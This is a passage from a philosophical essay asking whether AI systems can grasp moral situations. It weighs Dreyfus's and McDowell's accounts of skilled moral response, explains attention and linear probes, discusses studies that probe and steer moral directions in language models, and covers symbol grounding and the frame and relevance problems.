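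Only some of these worries concern perception. A system that perceived every defendant perfectly by the standards of 2026 would still be out of date by 2050 if nobody updated it. The worry that AI reduces people to quantifiable data is more relevant to perception, and it clearly applies to a sentencing grid. It applies less well to a language model, which can process the whole case file, including a letter from the defendant's mother. The model does turn the letter into numbers, but that alone doesn't determine what it can recognize in it. Van Grunsven makes the deeper claim that machines cannot see people as people because nothing affects them. She argues for this from enactivism and offers no experiment, so anyone who doubts the theory has little other reason to accept the claim.

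### Does skilled response involve concepts?

John McDowell and Dreyfus both take practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, to be the ability to see what a particular situation requires and to respond at once. (McDowell's argument that no set of rules could capture this ability is covered in "Picking out what matters morally".) But McDowell says concepts are always involved when a wise person sees what to do, a view Dreyfus attacked in *Overcoming the myth of the mental* (2006).

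At first, Dreyfus assumed that concepts had to be general, like the terms in a rule. McDowell replied that they can be specific to a situation, as when a carpenter notices that this hammer is too heavy for this job. Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, accepted the correction but argued that when things go well, the carpenter doesn't notice the hammer as anything. A person's hand shapes itself to a doorknob without the person seeing a doorknob, and a grandmaster once said that under extreme time pressure his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. Dreyfus (2007), in *The return of the myth of the mental*, describes what guides such action as non-conceptual and non-linguistic. He adds that paying attention to one's own performance reduces it to competence at best. Cheng, in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, traces these shifts in Dreyfus's position and argues that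 all of them rest on the same false assumption.

McDowell holds that adults use their conceptual capacities even when they act without thinking. There is always an "I do" in action, he says, whether or not anyone attends to it. Dreyfus considers this a mistake, because people use a capacity on some occasions and not on others. An accountant's ability to add is indeed unused while she swims, but she relies on her knowledge of English whenever she laughs at a joke in English, although she pays no attention to it.

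Some moral responses depend on concepts, and others may not. Catching a stranger's elbow as he falls may need no more concepts than turning a doorknob. But Carol's answer to Mrs Hobday is a sentence about a husband, and it may break a promise, which nobody could make or keep without some grasp of what a promise is. Dreyfus's examples come largely from sport, chess and moving about a room, which makes his case look more general than it is. *Two Forms of Deliberation* identifies a related gap in his argument. Dreyfus cites cases where reflection interferes with skill and infers that concepts and reasons are absent from all absorbed action, but the cases don't support such a broad conclusion.

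Both positions have consequences for language models, though neither man was discussing them. If Dreyfus is right, the best part of moral skill was never in words, so a system that learned from text would have the rules people give to beginners and the explanations they give afterwards, but not the skill itself. However, people also write down what they did. Novels, court testimony and care-home notes record many responses along with their circumstances, and a learner might find patterns there that the people involved could not have stated. A network also stores what it learns from text as a large set of numerical settings that dispose it to respond in certain ways, which is closer to Dreyfus's picture of expertise than a rulebook is. His position therefore gives the most reason to expect failure where tone of voice, posture and timing matter and nobody has described them.

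Language is much less of an obstacle on McDowell's position. He describes moral upbringing as being led into a conceptual space and learning to admire and enjoy the right actions, and a good deal of that happens through talk. But he thinks that concepts in action belong to someone who acts for reasons and is aware of doing so. A system that applied the word "cruel" correctly in every case might have mastered the word without being such an agent. On this view, training on language could take a machine a long way towards answering the understanding reading of "cannot grasp", but it would not answer the action reading.

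### The practised bigot

A landlord might take one look at an applicant and know she "won't fit in". He applies no rule and doesn't deliberate. He is pleased with himself afterwards, and the neighbours he respects approve. By the Dreyfuses' criteria, he could be an ethical expert in his community. O'Connor explains the wider problem in *The Phenomenology of Everyday Expertise and the Emancipatory Interest*. If absorbed action lies outside the realm of reasons altogether, nobody can ask whether the landlord is acting on the wrong reasons.

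Dreyfus and Dreyfus say that people may legitimately question whether their community's ethics is just, but that such criticism needs an independent source, which the skill model does not provide. This keeps their account consistent, but it also means that expertise in their sense is skill in a community's ethics, which a person can have while judging very badly.

In the interview, Dreyfus suggested that criticism can start with a breakdown. Wheelchair users became so frustrated with inaccessible pavements that they stopped taking them for granted and drew attention to them, and the pavements changed. His interviewers added that disabled people in Denver had got onto bus steps to force the city to respond. But in both cases the breakdown happened first to the people being shut out. The landlord experiences no such breakdown, so he has to learn from someone else that anything is wrong.

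Moral perception offers a better reply, because perception can be mistaken. For a long time, non-autistic people saw autistic people's movements and expressions as meaningless. Van Grunsven argues that they were failing to see meaning that was there, and that a parent can gradually learn to see it. By that standard, the landlord is wrong despite being fluent. Murdoch called seeing other people properly an endless task, so fluency would not show that anyone had finished it.

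People may not always find such mistakes by looking harder. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. Van Grunsven reports that employers won 92 per cent of court cases in the ten years after it took effect, and suggests that judges' ways of seeing disabled people undermined the law. The figure does not establish this, since many of the claims may have been weak. But if she is right, legislators writing a general rule did better by disabled people than judges dealing with particular workers and their circumstances. Van Grunsven also tentatively suggests that AI could serve judges as a "sparring partner" by flagging patterns of bias in their decisions. A judge would need such help only if being immersed in the situation had kept him from seeing something that a system outside it could detect.

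Premise 2 still stands, because the landlord's case shows only that immersion is not sufficient for understanding. The case does rule out any argument that treats a fluent, involved response as proof that a person has understood.

### New cases

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that good people could trust their immediate responses only in simple, familiar situations. The better they were, the more often novel and complicated situations would perplex them and force them to deliberate. Dreyfus and Dreyfus answer that he confused the complicated with the unfamiliar. A chess grandmaster responds immediately to positions that baffle weaker players, because he has met so many like them. The basketball player Larry Bird said that he had often passed the ball before realising it.

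The brothers accept that experts sometimes deliberate. Experts who feel torn between two responses look for more information until only one remains compelling. If they worry about tunnel vision, they go back over how they came to see the situation as they do and attend to things they had passed over. They then talk to people who disagree, and each person tells the story that led to their view. They may still disagree, although each should be able to appreciate the other's decision. Experts fall back on principles only when a case resembles nothing in their experience, as with the philosophers' dilemmas about whom to throw out of a lifeboat, and the brothers expect the results to be crude.

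This describes well what Carol might do on remembering her promise. She would start by asking what Mrs Hobday had been like that day and whether she had mentioned the promise since, rather than by looking for a universal principle. She might also talk it over with the daughter.

The reply is weaker where people do not recognise that a case is new. Dewey warned that experts' intuitions follow fixed habits, and the brothers quote the warning with approval. A doctor who has spent forty years telling relatives what is best may do the same, without hesitating, with a patient who wants to decide for herself. Practices also change faster than anyone can accumulate regrets to learn from. When ventilators first allowed doctors to keep a body breathing after the brain had died, no one had years of experience with such cases, so people had to argue about general questions such as what death is. Even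 if their conclusions were crude, they could not have relied on experienced intuition instead.

The distinction between two kinds of deliberation also affects how to interpret tests of AI systems. A dilemma with two options and no way to ask questions pushes both people and machines towards the detached reasoning that the brothers consider second-best. They would therefore have little reason to be impressed by a model's high score or worried by a person's low one. A test closer to their account would let the system ask for more information and would record what it asked about.

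### Giving reasons to one another

Mrs Hobday's daughter may want to know why Carol said what she said. If the answer is that an expert just sees what to do, and that only other experts can recognize an expert, she cannot tell Carol from a confident fraud. A defendant who loses in court is even worse off, because an appeal has to challenge the court's reasons.

*Two Forms of Deliberation* uses Aristotle's contrast between virtue and skill to turn this into an argument about responsibility. A pot is well made if it turns out well, whatever the potter had in mind, but an act is done justly only if the agent knows what he is doing and chooses it for its own sake. If Dreyfus's expert responds without reasons or choice, it is hard to see how anyone could hold him responsible for what he does.

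Coeckelbergh (2018) reports in *Skillful coping with and through technologies* that Dreyfus regarded the reasons experts give as "retroactive rationalizations". Haidt, quoted by Heijmeskamp, makes a similar empirical claim: people have quick moral intuitions and make up justifications when someone asks for them. On responsibility, Dreyfus replied that my coping is mine because I can break it off. This concedes more than he intended, because Carol can break off when a colleague whispers "you promised her", and she would then be responding to a reason.

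McDowell has an easier answer, because he thinks that seeing a situation in a certain way is itself having a reason, and does not think of deliberation as applying rules from a distance. When Carol says "she was alone and frightened", she is reporting what she saw, and need not be citing a principle or inventing an excuse. She may be mistaken about herself, as Haidt's work suggests people often are, but others can question and correct a mistaken report.

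Coeckelbergh distinguishes two versions of the claim that experts stop relying on rules. On the strong view, which he attributes to Dreyfus, experts use no rules within their field of expertise. On the weak view, they use rules or unspoken know-how as the situation demands. The weak view fits nearly everything in the brothers' descriptions and allows Carol to answer the daughter. It is also enough for a version of premise 2, since immersion might still be the only way to acquire the know-how.

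### What fluent response can show about its causes

The evidence for skilled coping consists mostly of reports of what it is like. Dreyfus cites athletes who describe being in the zone and Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that there was no "I" in his experience when he ran after a streetcar. Such reports are good evidence about the experience but much poorer evidence about what produces the response. People recognise a friend's face instantly, for example, but have no idea how they do it.

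The brothers carried out one experiment, in which they had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers given as beeps at about one a second. He more than held his own in a series of games against a slightly weaker, master-level player. This suggests that Kaplan did not need conscious analysis to play well, though he was the only player tested. The result doesn't rule out that his brain represented the position on the board, because a representation, as defined at the start, can guide a person without their noticing it.

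Dreyfus, who denied that skill requires even unnoticed representations, followed Merleau-Ponty in holding that people store it as dispositions to respond to situations. Yet in a note to his *Response to McDowell* he sided with "actor-critic reinforcement learning models" as accounts of skilled action. In such a model, one part (the actor) selects actions, while another (the critic) keeps an estimate, $V(s)$, of the total reward to expect from a situation $s$. After each action, the system calculates

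$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If $\delta$ is positive, things have gone better than expected, so the system raises its estimate and makes the action more likely in future. If it is negative, the system does the reverse.

The estimate $V(s)$ stands for future reward, and the signal $\delta$ corrects it when it is wrong. It also guides behaviour by training the actor. It is therefore a representation, although a person whose brain worked this way might feel only that the situation drew the right response out of them. Dreyfus's own description also suggests that the brain uses representations. He says that it compares current performance with how things went in the past and sends an alarm when something is going wrong, which it could hardly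 do without some trace of that past.

A Dreyfusian can reply that Dreyfus was arguing against a richer kind of representation, an inner description of the world and of a goal, which the agent consults before acting. An estimate of future reward is nothing like that. The reply is fair, and phenomenology does give any theory of skill something to explain, such as why attending to a throw can ruin it. But representations in this richer sense are no more obviously present in a neural network than in a driver's brain. Defenders of premise 3 can't use the rich sense for machines and the thin sense for people. We can't tell from how skilled response feels whether human cognition relies on representations. The next section takes up that question.

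## What AI systems represent, and whether humans differ

Premise 3 is that AI systems represent situations without being immersed in them. The numbers in a network are representations only if they stand for something, can be inaccurate, and guide what the network does. Changing with the input is not enough, since a tree's rings also change with its age. Researchers can test some of these conditions. If AI systems do represent moral situations, the next question is whether that puts them in a different position from people.

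### From written symbols to learned vectors

The programs that Dreyfus first attacked worked with symbols whose meanings a programmer had written explicitly into the code. A standard example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. A user could type "Pick up a big red block", and the program would move a block in a simulated world of blocks, cones and balls. As Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Winograd linked words such as "red" and "block" to features of this world by hand. He also wrote rules for parsing sentences, drawing inferences and acting, along with axioms stating, for example, that no two blocks can be in the same place.

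A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a *vector*. Training adjusts these vectors to help the model predict text, so words that people use in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vectors for "cruel" and "heartless" should be close, although nobody assigned meanings to the vectors or entered the words as synonyms.

Learned vectors are harder to interpret than the symbols in SHRDLU. No one decided what a learned vector stands for, so researchers have to find out by experiment, and they may disagree about how to read the results.

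### How context changes a word's vector

The opening section described how *attention* turns scores into weights. The scores come from three further lists of numbers that the network computes for each token, called a *query*, a *key* and a *value*.

1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers, which gives the token's query, key and value.
2. To update token $i$, it compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$ up to and including $i$. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. Without the division, longer lists would tend to give larger scores, and nearly all the weight would fall on one token.
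3. It converts the scores into weights with the formula given earlier, which is called softmax.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

If $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are tables with one row for each token's query, key and value, the whole calculation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. It compares the phrases "wedding envelope" and "inspector envelope", with $d = 4$, so $\sqrt{d} = 2$. The query of "envelope" is (2, 0, 2, 0) and its key is (0, 1, 0, 1). The key of "wedding" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the key of "inspector" is (1, 0, 1, 0). The values have only two numbers each, which we label celebration and corruption: (1, 1) for "envelope", (4, 0) for "wedding" and (0, 4) for "inspector".

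| Phrase | Score of first word | Score of "envelope" | Weights | Result for "envelope" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding envelope | 2 / 2 = 1 | 0 / 2 = 0 | 0.73 and 0.27 | (3.19, 0.27) |
| inspector envelope | 4 / 2 = 2 | 0 / 2 = 0 | 0.88 and 0.12 | (0.12, 3.64) |

The network adds this result to its existing vector for "envelope", so the word now has a different vector in each phrase. A real model makes several such comparisons in parallel in every layer. Its vectors have thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one clear concept like "corruption".

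Attention therefore lets the envelope's vector vary with what handing it over would amount to, whereas a fixed symbol stays the same. But the example works only because we decided in advance what the two numbers meant. In a trained model, researchers have to find out whether anything in the vectors corresponds to corruption, usually with a probe.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that researchers train on a network's vectors while leaving the network itself unchanged. Suppose they want to know whether a model's vectors distinguish sentences about cruelty from neutral ones. They run labelled sentences through the model, record a vector $h$ for each, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

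$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the cruel sentences and close to 0 for the others. They then try the probe on sentences it has not met. If it does well, the vectors contain information about the difference, and $w$ gives the *direction* in which the two kinds of sentence differ most usefully for the probe.

A probe's success in detecting cruelty from a network's vectors doesn't show that the network uses this information. The probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies cruelty in the examples, such as violent vocabulary. To test these possibilities, researchers need control conditions and experiments that change the vectors and measure the effect on the output.

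### Six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes for six kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The list comes from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that human moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns. The main experiment used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2 that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Each concern had 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Another language model wrote the sentences from examples that a person supplied. The experiment used 32 pairs to train each probe and the other 8 to test it.

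Every probe reached perfect accuracy in at least one layer. That is less impressive than it sounds, since each had 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training sentences, and a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 per cent. The more informative result is how the six directions relate to one another. Reblitz-Richardson measured this by their cosine,

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{w_a \cdot w_b}{\|w_a\|\,\|w_b\|},$$

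which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the model had only a general alarm for moral content, the cosines would be close to 1. If it treated care, fairness and the rest as unrelated topics, they would be close to 0.

The average cosine between the moral directions was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are distinct but have something in common. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle. When the non-moral probes all shared one pool of neutral sentences, however, their average rose to 0.53, higher than the moral figure, because each direction then included the general difference between that pool and everything else. Pairing each sentence with its own neutral twin removes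 this effect.

The moral directions might still have emotion in common rather than morality. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that one probe for sentiment is not enough to rule this out. The probes also seem to rely heavily on individual words. They already scored at least 94 per cent in the earliest layer, before the network had much chance to combine words into an account of what someone did.

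The model's organisation also did not match the psychologists' theory. Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that bind groups. The directions did not fall into these groups in any layer, and care was most often paired with sanctity. However, six directions can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the statistical test could not have confirmed the theory's grouping. When Reblitz-Richardson let an algorithm sort a larger model's vectors for moral sentences without labels, the clusters barely corresponded to the six concerns, with agreement peaking at 0.03 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The six concerns can be read from the vectors, but the vectors vary more in other ways.

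### How the model encodes dilemmas

The same study used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each pair and asked how much of its direction could be made by combining the directions for its two component concerns. The share was

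$$S = \|\mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(w_A, w_B)}\, w_{\text{dilemma}}\|^2,$$

where $w_{\text{dilemma}}$ has length 1, so that $S$ is 1 if the dilemma is nothing but a mixture of the two concerns and 0 if it is independent of them.

$S$ averaged 0.118. A random direction would give about 0.001, but the better baseline is pairs of concerns that the dilemma did not involve, which gave 0.044. So the direction for a care–authority dilemma is more closely related to care and authority than to, say, fairness and sanctity. The two components also contributed almost equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the moral tension itself rather than a judgment already made about it.

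That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. About 88 per cent of each dilemma direction lies outside the two component concerns, and the study's analysis suggests that this remainder at least partly reflects the difference between telling a story and making a plain statement. The probes also had to distinguish dilemmas only from neutral sentences, not from sentences in which care and authority agreed. A story about a nurse relieving a patient's pain exactly as protocol required might produce the same balance. Without that comparison, equal contributions show only that the text is about both concerns.

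None of these probes tests what premise 1 makes important, which is whether a model represents the same words differently when they amount to a different act. The care home suggests a way to do it. Researchers could give a model the four stories about Carol, each ending with "He isn't here just now", and check whether a probe for lying responds to that last sentence only in the story where she lies. They would need many such sets of stories, and would have to take the vectors from the shared sentence alone, whereas Reblitz-Richardson averaged over the whole text. (Tests of what models *answer* when such details change belong to "Picking out what matters morally".)

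### Do the directions affect what models do?

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied more models, and larger ones. They used seven models trained only to predict text, plus the version of each that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. They left out liberty and studied the other five concerns. For each concern, they averaged the model's vectors for about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, instead of training probes. Some of the contrasting scenarios broke social conventions without raising a moral issue.

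They then checked these directions against Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven text-prediction models, posts about a concern tended to lie further along its direction. The agreement with human labels was sometimes slight. The researchers report scores above 0.55 in all 35 cases, which is a low threshold because guessing scores 0.5. The pattern was already present before later training, which strengthened the care direction in one Llama model, for example, and weakened all five directions in one Qwen model.

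To find out whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues *steered* the models. While a model was running, they changed its vector $h$ at a chosen layer to

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction for a concern and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. The models then filled in a questionnaire on which people rate statements about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the ratings moved roughly in proportion to the push, up when $\alpha$ was positive and down when it was negative. The researchers also split some of the models' vectors into narrower features using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that redescribes each vector as a sum of a few items from a large stock. One model had separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress. Pushing on the ten features closest to a concern usually moved the ratings at least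 as much as pushing on the concern's overall direction.

These results distinguish the vectors from tree rings, because changing the vectors changes the model's output. But steering the model along a direction shows only that later layers respond to it, not that the model relies on it without steering. Removing the direction would be a better test. Reblitz-Richardson did this in a 7-billion-parameter model and found effects specific to each concern, but did not check the effect of removing a random direction. Rating "how much do I value compassion?" is also very different from recognising that a particular remark to a particular widow is unkind. The evidence so far indicates that language models have internal states that vary with broad moral topics and can influence their answers about values. These states are representations only if there is also something they can be wrong about.

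### Are the vectors about anything but words?

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* argues that people's words belong to a world of tools, purposes and other people, whereas a model has only the traces this world has left in text, and its "tokens refer only to tokens". The paper's example is a request to explain how Aristotle learned from Galileo. A model may write fluently about Galileo's telescope and its effect on Aristotle's cosmology, because the names and topics go together, but miss that Aristotle lived centuries earlier.

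The example is not very strong evidence. The paper reports that the same model often gives the correct dates when asked, and that current models are less likely to make the mistake. The model therefore had the information about chronology but failed to use it. People do this too, for example when they agree to a meeting on a date they know is a public holiday. The paper replies that the improvements are filters that mask the underlying flaw, which will come back in other forms. But if every success is treated as masking while failures still count as signs of the flaw, it is hard to see what model behavior could count against the diagnosis.

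There are better arguments for the same conclusion. Stevan Harnad, who named the *symbol grounding problem* in 1990, asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each word would lead only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later imagined an extremely clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between castaways on two islands and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers them itself. It has never seen a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

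Bender and Koller expected the castaways to detect the octopus when they asked it something like how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore suppose that the castaways never notice, and ask whether the octopus's messages would still lack meaning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model's states can be about the world. They argue that the kind of grounding that matters is *referential*, meaning whatever connects a representation to the thing it represents. Links to other words don't provide this. Neither do links to images or sensations inside the same system, because what connects those to the world would still need explaining. In a later blog post, they set out two conditions that together would provide it. The state must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes,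 and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carried that information.

Text can supply the causal link to the world, since people write under the influence of what they see and do. Most people also know about quarks only in this indirect way, although they don't depend on it for everything they know. Selection can come from the later stage of training. If developers reward accurate answers, states that help the model give them persist because of what they indicate about the world. The account also allows for error, because a state selected for indicating one thing can occur when that thing is absent. Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Networks trained only to predict moves in a board game develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and these states influence their predictions.

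The account is less reassuring when applied to morality. Whether Aristotle lived before Galileo doesn't depend on the people rating the answers, but when raters reward a model for calling a remark cruel, they reward what *they* find cruel. The states that survive training may have the function of indicating what raters will approve, which differs from cruelty whenever the raters are mistaken. Children learn partly from approval too, but a boy who teases his sister can also see from her face that the adults who laughed were wrong. A model has only what people have written about such faces, which is extensive but second-hand. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a network's states may have content that doesn't match human concepts. A direction that experimenters label "care" might represent something else that overlaps with care in the texts they tested.

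Not everyone accepts that the problem is solved even for ordinary facts. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but maintains that language models still lack a solution. A reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causal chains change nothing in principle. This is right about understanding, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim otherwise. They hold that a system can have states with content without having a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what solving the problem is worth if it is not supposed to be evidence that the models understand language.

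This account of representation gives a sense in which a model can *represent* that a payment is a bribe, and be wrong about it, even if we leave open whether it understands bribery. So the part of premise 3 that says AI systems have representations can be true, although the experiments support it only for broad moral topics. But people probably have such representations too, which is a problem for the argument about moral situations.

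### Humans represent too

If having representations kept AI systems from being involved in moral situations, it would keep people from being involved in them too, because cognitive science also explains human abilities by representations. When a woman in a dark hotel room reaches for the light switch where it would be at home, the natural explanation is that something in her brain represents the switch's position incorrectly. Having that representation doesn't make her any less involved in trying to turn on the light.

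Even critics of mainstream cognitive science have conceded much of this. In a passage quoted in *An Alternative to Cognitivism* (Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito, 2023), Varela and his co-authors called the broad notion of representation "relatively uncontroversial" since the decline of behaviourism. They disputed that intelligence consists of operating on a code of symbols in the brain, as a computer does with the symbols in its memory, and language models do not obviously do that either.

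Studies of moral thinking in the brain use methods much like those for language models. Yu and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which different moral concerns activate overlapping areas, but researchers can tell them apart by the pattern of activity. This closely resembles finding six directions in a language model that are distinct but share a component. No one takes the brain scans as evidence that the volunteers were merely processing descriptions rather than immersed in a situation, so decodable patterns in a machine can't count as evidence against its being immersed either.

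This objection removes one reason for thinking that AI systems are not immersed, but it doesn't show that they are. A defender of premise 3 can respond either by denying that people have representations in the way that machines do, or by finding something else that people have and machines lack.

### Doing without representations

Dreyfus denied that skilled people rely on representations. *An Alternative to Cognitivism* develops this view using Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind man and his cane. Merleau-Ponty thought that once the man is used to the cane, he feels the kerb at its tip, and the cane is no longer an object he has to interpret. On his account, habit relieves the man of having to work out the cane's position from the pressure on his hand and then the kerb's shape from the cane's position, as a theorist who believes in representations might say he does.

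Beckmann and colleagues then apply the same ideas to artificial neural networks. They argue that researchers say networks learn representations because of a philosophical picture, not because the technical evidence requires it. In a conventional program, a programmer decides what each symbol stands for, but nobody has managed to break a network's processing down into steps that operate on symbols. Engineers reuse a network's internal numbers for other tasks and call them representations, but Beckmann and colleagues reply that these are representations *for the engineer*. They prefer to say that training settles into a network's weights as experience settles into habits. A network trained on upright faces fails on upside-down ones, and people also find upside-down faces strange. If both had stored a symbolic description of a face, they could have rotated it.

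This helps correct the idea that a network must contain something like an encyclopaedia, but it is less helpful to someone defending premise 3. Dreyfus himself welcomed neural networks as a model of how the past can affect present action without the brain storing specific memories. If people lack representations because their experience has become habit, and networks work in a similar way, then networks lack them too, and AI systems do not "only represent" situations. People and machines are alike in this respect whether we attribute representations to both or to neither.

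The steering experiments are also evidence against the claim that the patterns are representations only for the engineer. When Yu and colleagues shifted a model's activity along its direction for loyalty, the model's ratings changed, so the pattern had a role in the model itself. Beckmann and colleagues could accept this, because they mainly object to symbolic representations, and a direction in a vector space is not a symbol. They also allow the term "re-presentation", with a hyphen, for activity in a region of a network that has an identifiable role in what the network does. So their disagreement with the definition used here is small, since that definition does not specify whether a representation is a symbol, a habit or a pattern spread across thousands of numbers.

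### Lacking something further

The other response is that people do have representations, but differ from AI systems in other ways. Beckmann and colleagues mention two limits to their own comparison. A living body constantly readjusts to its situation, while the networks they discuss do not. People also acquire language by living with others in a shared world, and networks have no equivalent to this. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* instead takes its list of differences from Heidegger: temporality (understanding things in terms of a past, a present and possible futures), mood (the way feelings affect how a situation seems to someone) and care (being concerned about how things go).

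This is a more promising defence, but it changes the argument. The argument now rests on AI systems lacking a body, mood or care, and "AI systems only represent" becomes a label for whichever of these is missing. The defender has to show both that AI systems lack the feature and that nobody could grasp a moral situation without it. People who grasp situations normally have moods and bodies, but they also normally have kidneys, so what they normally have doesn't show what grasping a situation requires.

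Temporality shows how easily one of the two claims can be true without the other. Mrs Hobday asked Carol for the promise three years ago, and Carol's answer breaks it only because the promise came first and nobody released her from it. A language model given the story could represent that order of events, and could answer wrongly if it failed to. But it hasn't spent three years working with Mrs Hobday and gradually forgetting the promise. If temporality means keeping track of what happened when, models have some of it and their mistakes can be measured. If it means living through the time, they plausibly lack it, but then the Aristotle example is irrelevant, because a historian who knows that Aristotle could not have met Galileo didn't live through those centuries either.

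Mood is harder to judge. Carol's own tiredness might help her notice that Mrs Hobday is tired, or make her too impatient to notice anything. On a day when she felt nothing in particular, she could presumably still tell a question asked out of loneliness from a request for information. Heidegger would answer that feeling nothing in particular is also a mood. This is consistent with the claim that people always have a mood, but leaves it unclear what a system without one would get wrong.

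A missing body matters most for agents, which can act and find out what happened even if they lack anything like flesh (see "Acting in the world and telling which situation one is in"). Of the proposed differences between humans and AI systems, care has the most support. It could explain why Carol's representation of a lonely question moves her to sit down, while the same information in a care plan moves nobody. The objection that attention is not care needs an account of what caring is, because a formula for the firing of Carol's neurons would also contain nothing that looks like concern, just as the formula for attention does not.

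## Picking out what matters morally

Suppose Mrs Hobday's file runs to forty pages. It lists her tablets, her shoe size and how she takes her tea, and a note from three years ago records the promise. Anyone who answers her at four o'clock has to pick out the few facts that matter without going through them all one at a time. The difficulty of doing this is called the *relevance problem*. Dreyfus thought that people avoid it because they are immersed in their situations. If immersion is the only way to avoid it, a system that is not immersed in any situation should miss the promise, or give the tea as much weight as the promise. Researchers have begun to test parts of this behavioural prediction on language models.

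### From the frame problem to the relevance problem

In a 1969 paper, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to describe actions in formal logic so that a program could work out their results. They found that they had to specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If a program knows that a block is red and that someone has moved it, it can't deduce that the block is still red unless a programmer adds an axiom for this. With 100 actions and 100 properties, the program may need nearly 10,000 axioms, most of them for properties that an action leaves unchanged. This is the original *frame problem*. Logicians have since found compact ways to express that things stay the same unless something changes them.

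Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the harder problem of working out what is relevant. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The robot knows this, but it pulls the wagon out because it hasn't worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. They build a third that ignores irrelevant consequences, but it stays outside the room, identifying thousands of consequences to ignore.

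Jerry Fodor explained that there is no easy fix because almost anything a person knows can turn out to bear on almost anything else, so no one can mark facts in advance as safe to ignore. This is also true in moral cases. Mrs Hobday's shoe size has nothing to do with Ron, unless she is asking for him because her shoes hurt and he used to take them off for her.

### Rules for applying rules

Dreyfus argued that rules of relevance cannot solve the problem. Suppose the home tells its staff not to upset residents unnecessarily. Carol then has to decide whether telling Mrs Hobday about Ron is necessary. The manager adds that telling a resident something upsetting is necessary when the resident sincerely wants the truth. Carol then has to decide whether a question asked at four o'clock in an empty lounge is a sincere request for the truth or a way of asking for company. Another rule could cover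 that, but she would have to recognise when that rule applied. Dreyfus concluded that the regress has to end in something other than a rule, and that for people it ends because they are already in a situation where some things stand out as mattering.

The argument works against a system that consults a rule at every step. But a pocket calculator adds without looking up how to apply the rule for addition, because its circuits are arranged to produce the right sum. Any physical system that responds to anything, including Carol's nervous system, ends the regress in a similar way. In a language model, learned numbers determine how much weight the word "promised" gets when the model processes a later sentence about a husband, and no rule states when promises matter.

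So the regress gives no reason to think that networks cannot select what is relevant. But a network can end the regress and still select the wrong things, as the imaginary network that learned from a thousand cash bribes did.

### McDowell on uncodifiability

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell argues for *uncodifiability*, the thesis that no set of rules can capture what a virtuous person knows. A kind person is reliably sensitive to what kindness requires, and McDowell considers this sensitivity a form of knowledge. He thinks there is no principle from which, given the facts of a case, the person could deduce what to do, although many philosophers would expect the knowledge to consist of one. On his view, however carefully someone writes a code of kindness, cases will turn up where applying it mechanically strikes her as wrong. Her idea of kindness need not have changed, because no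 formula could have captured it.

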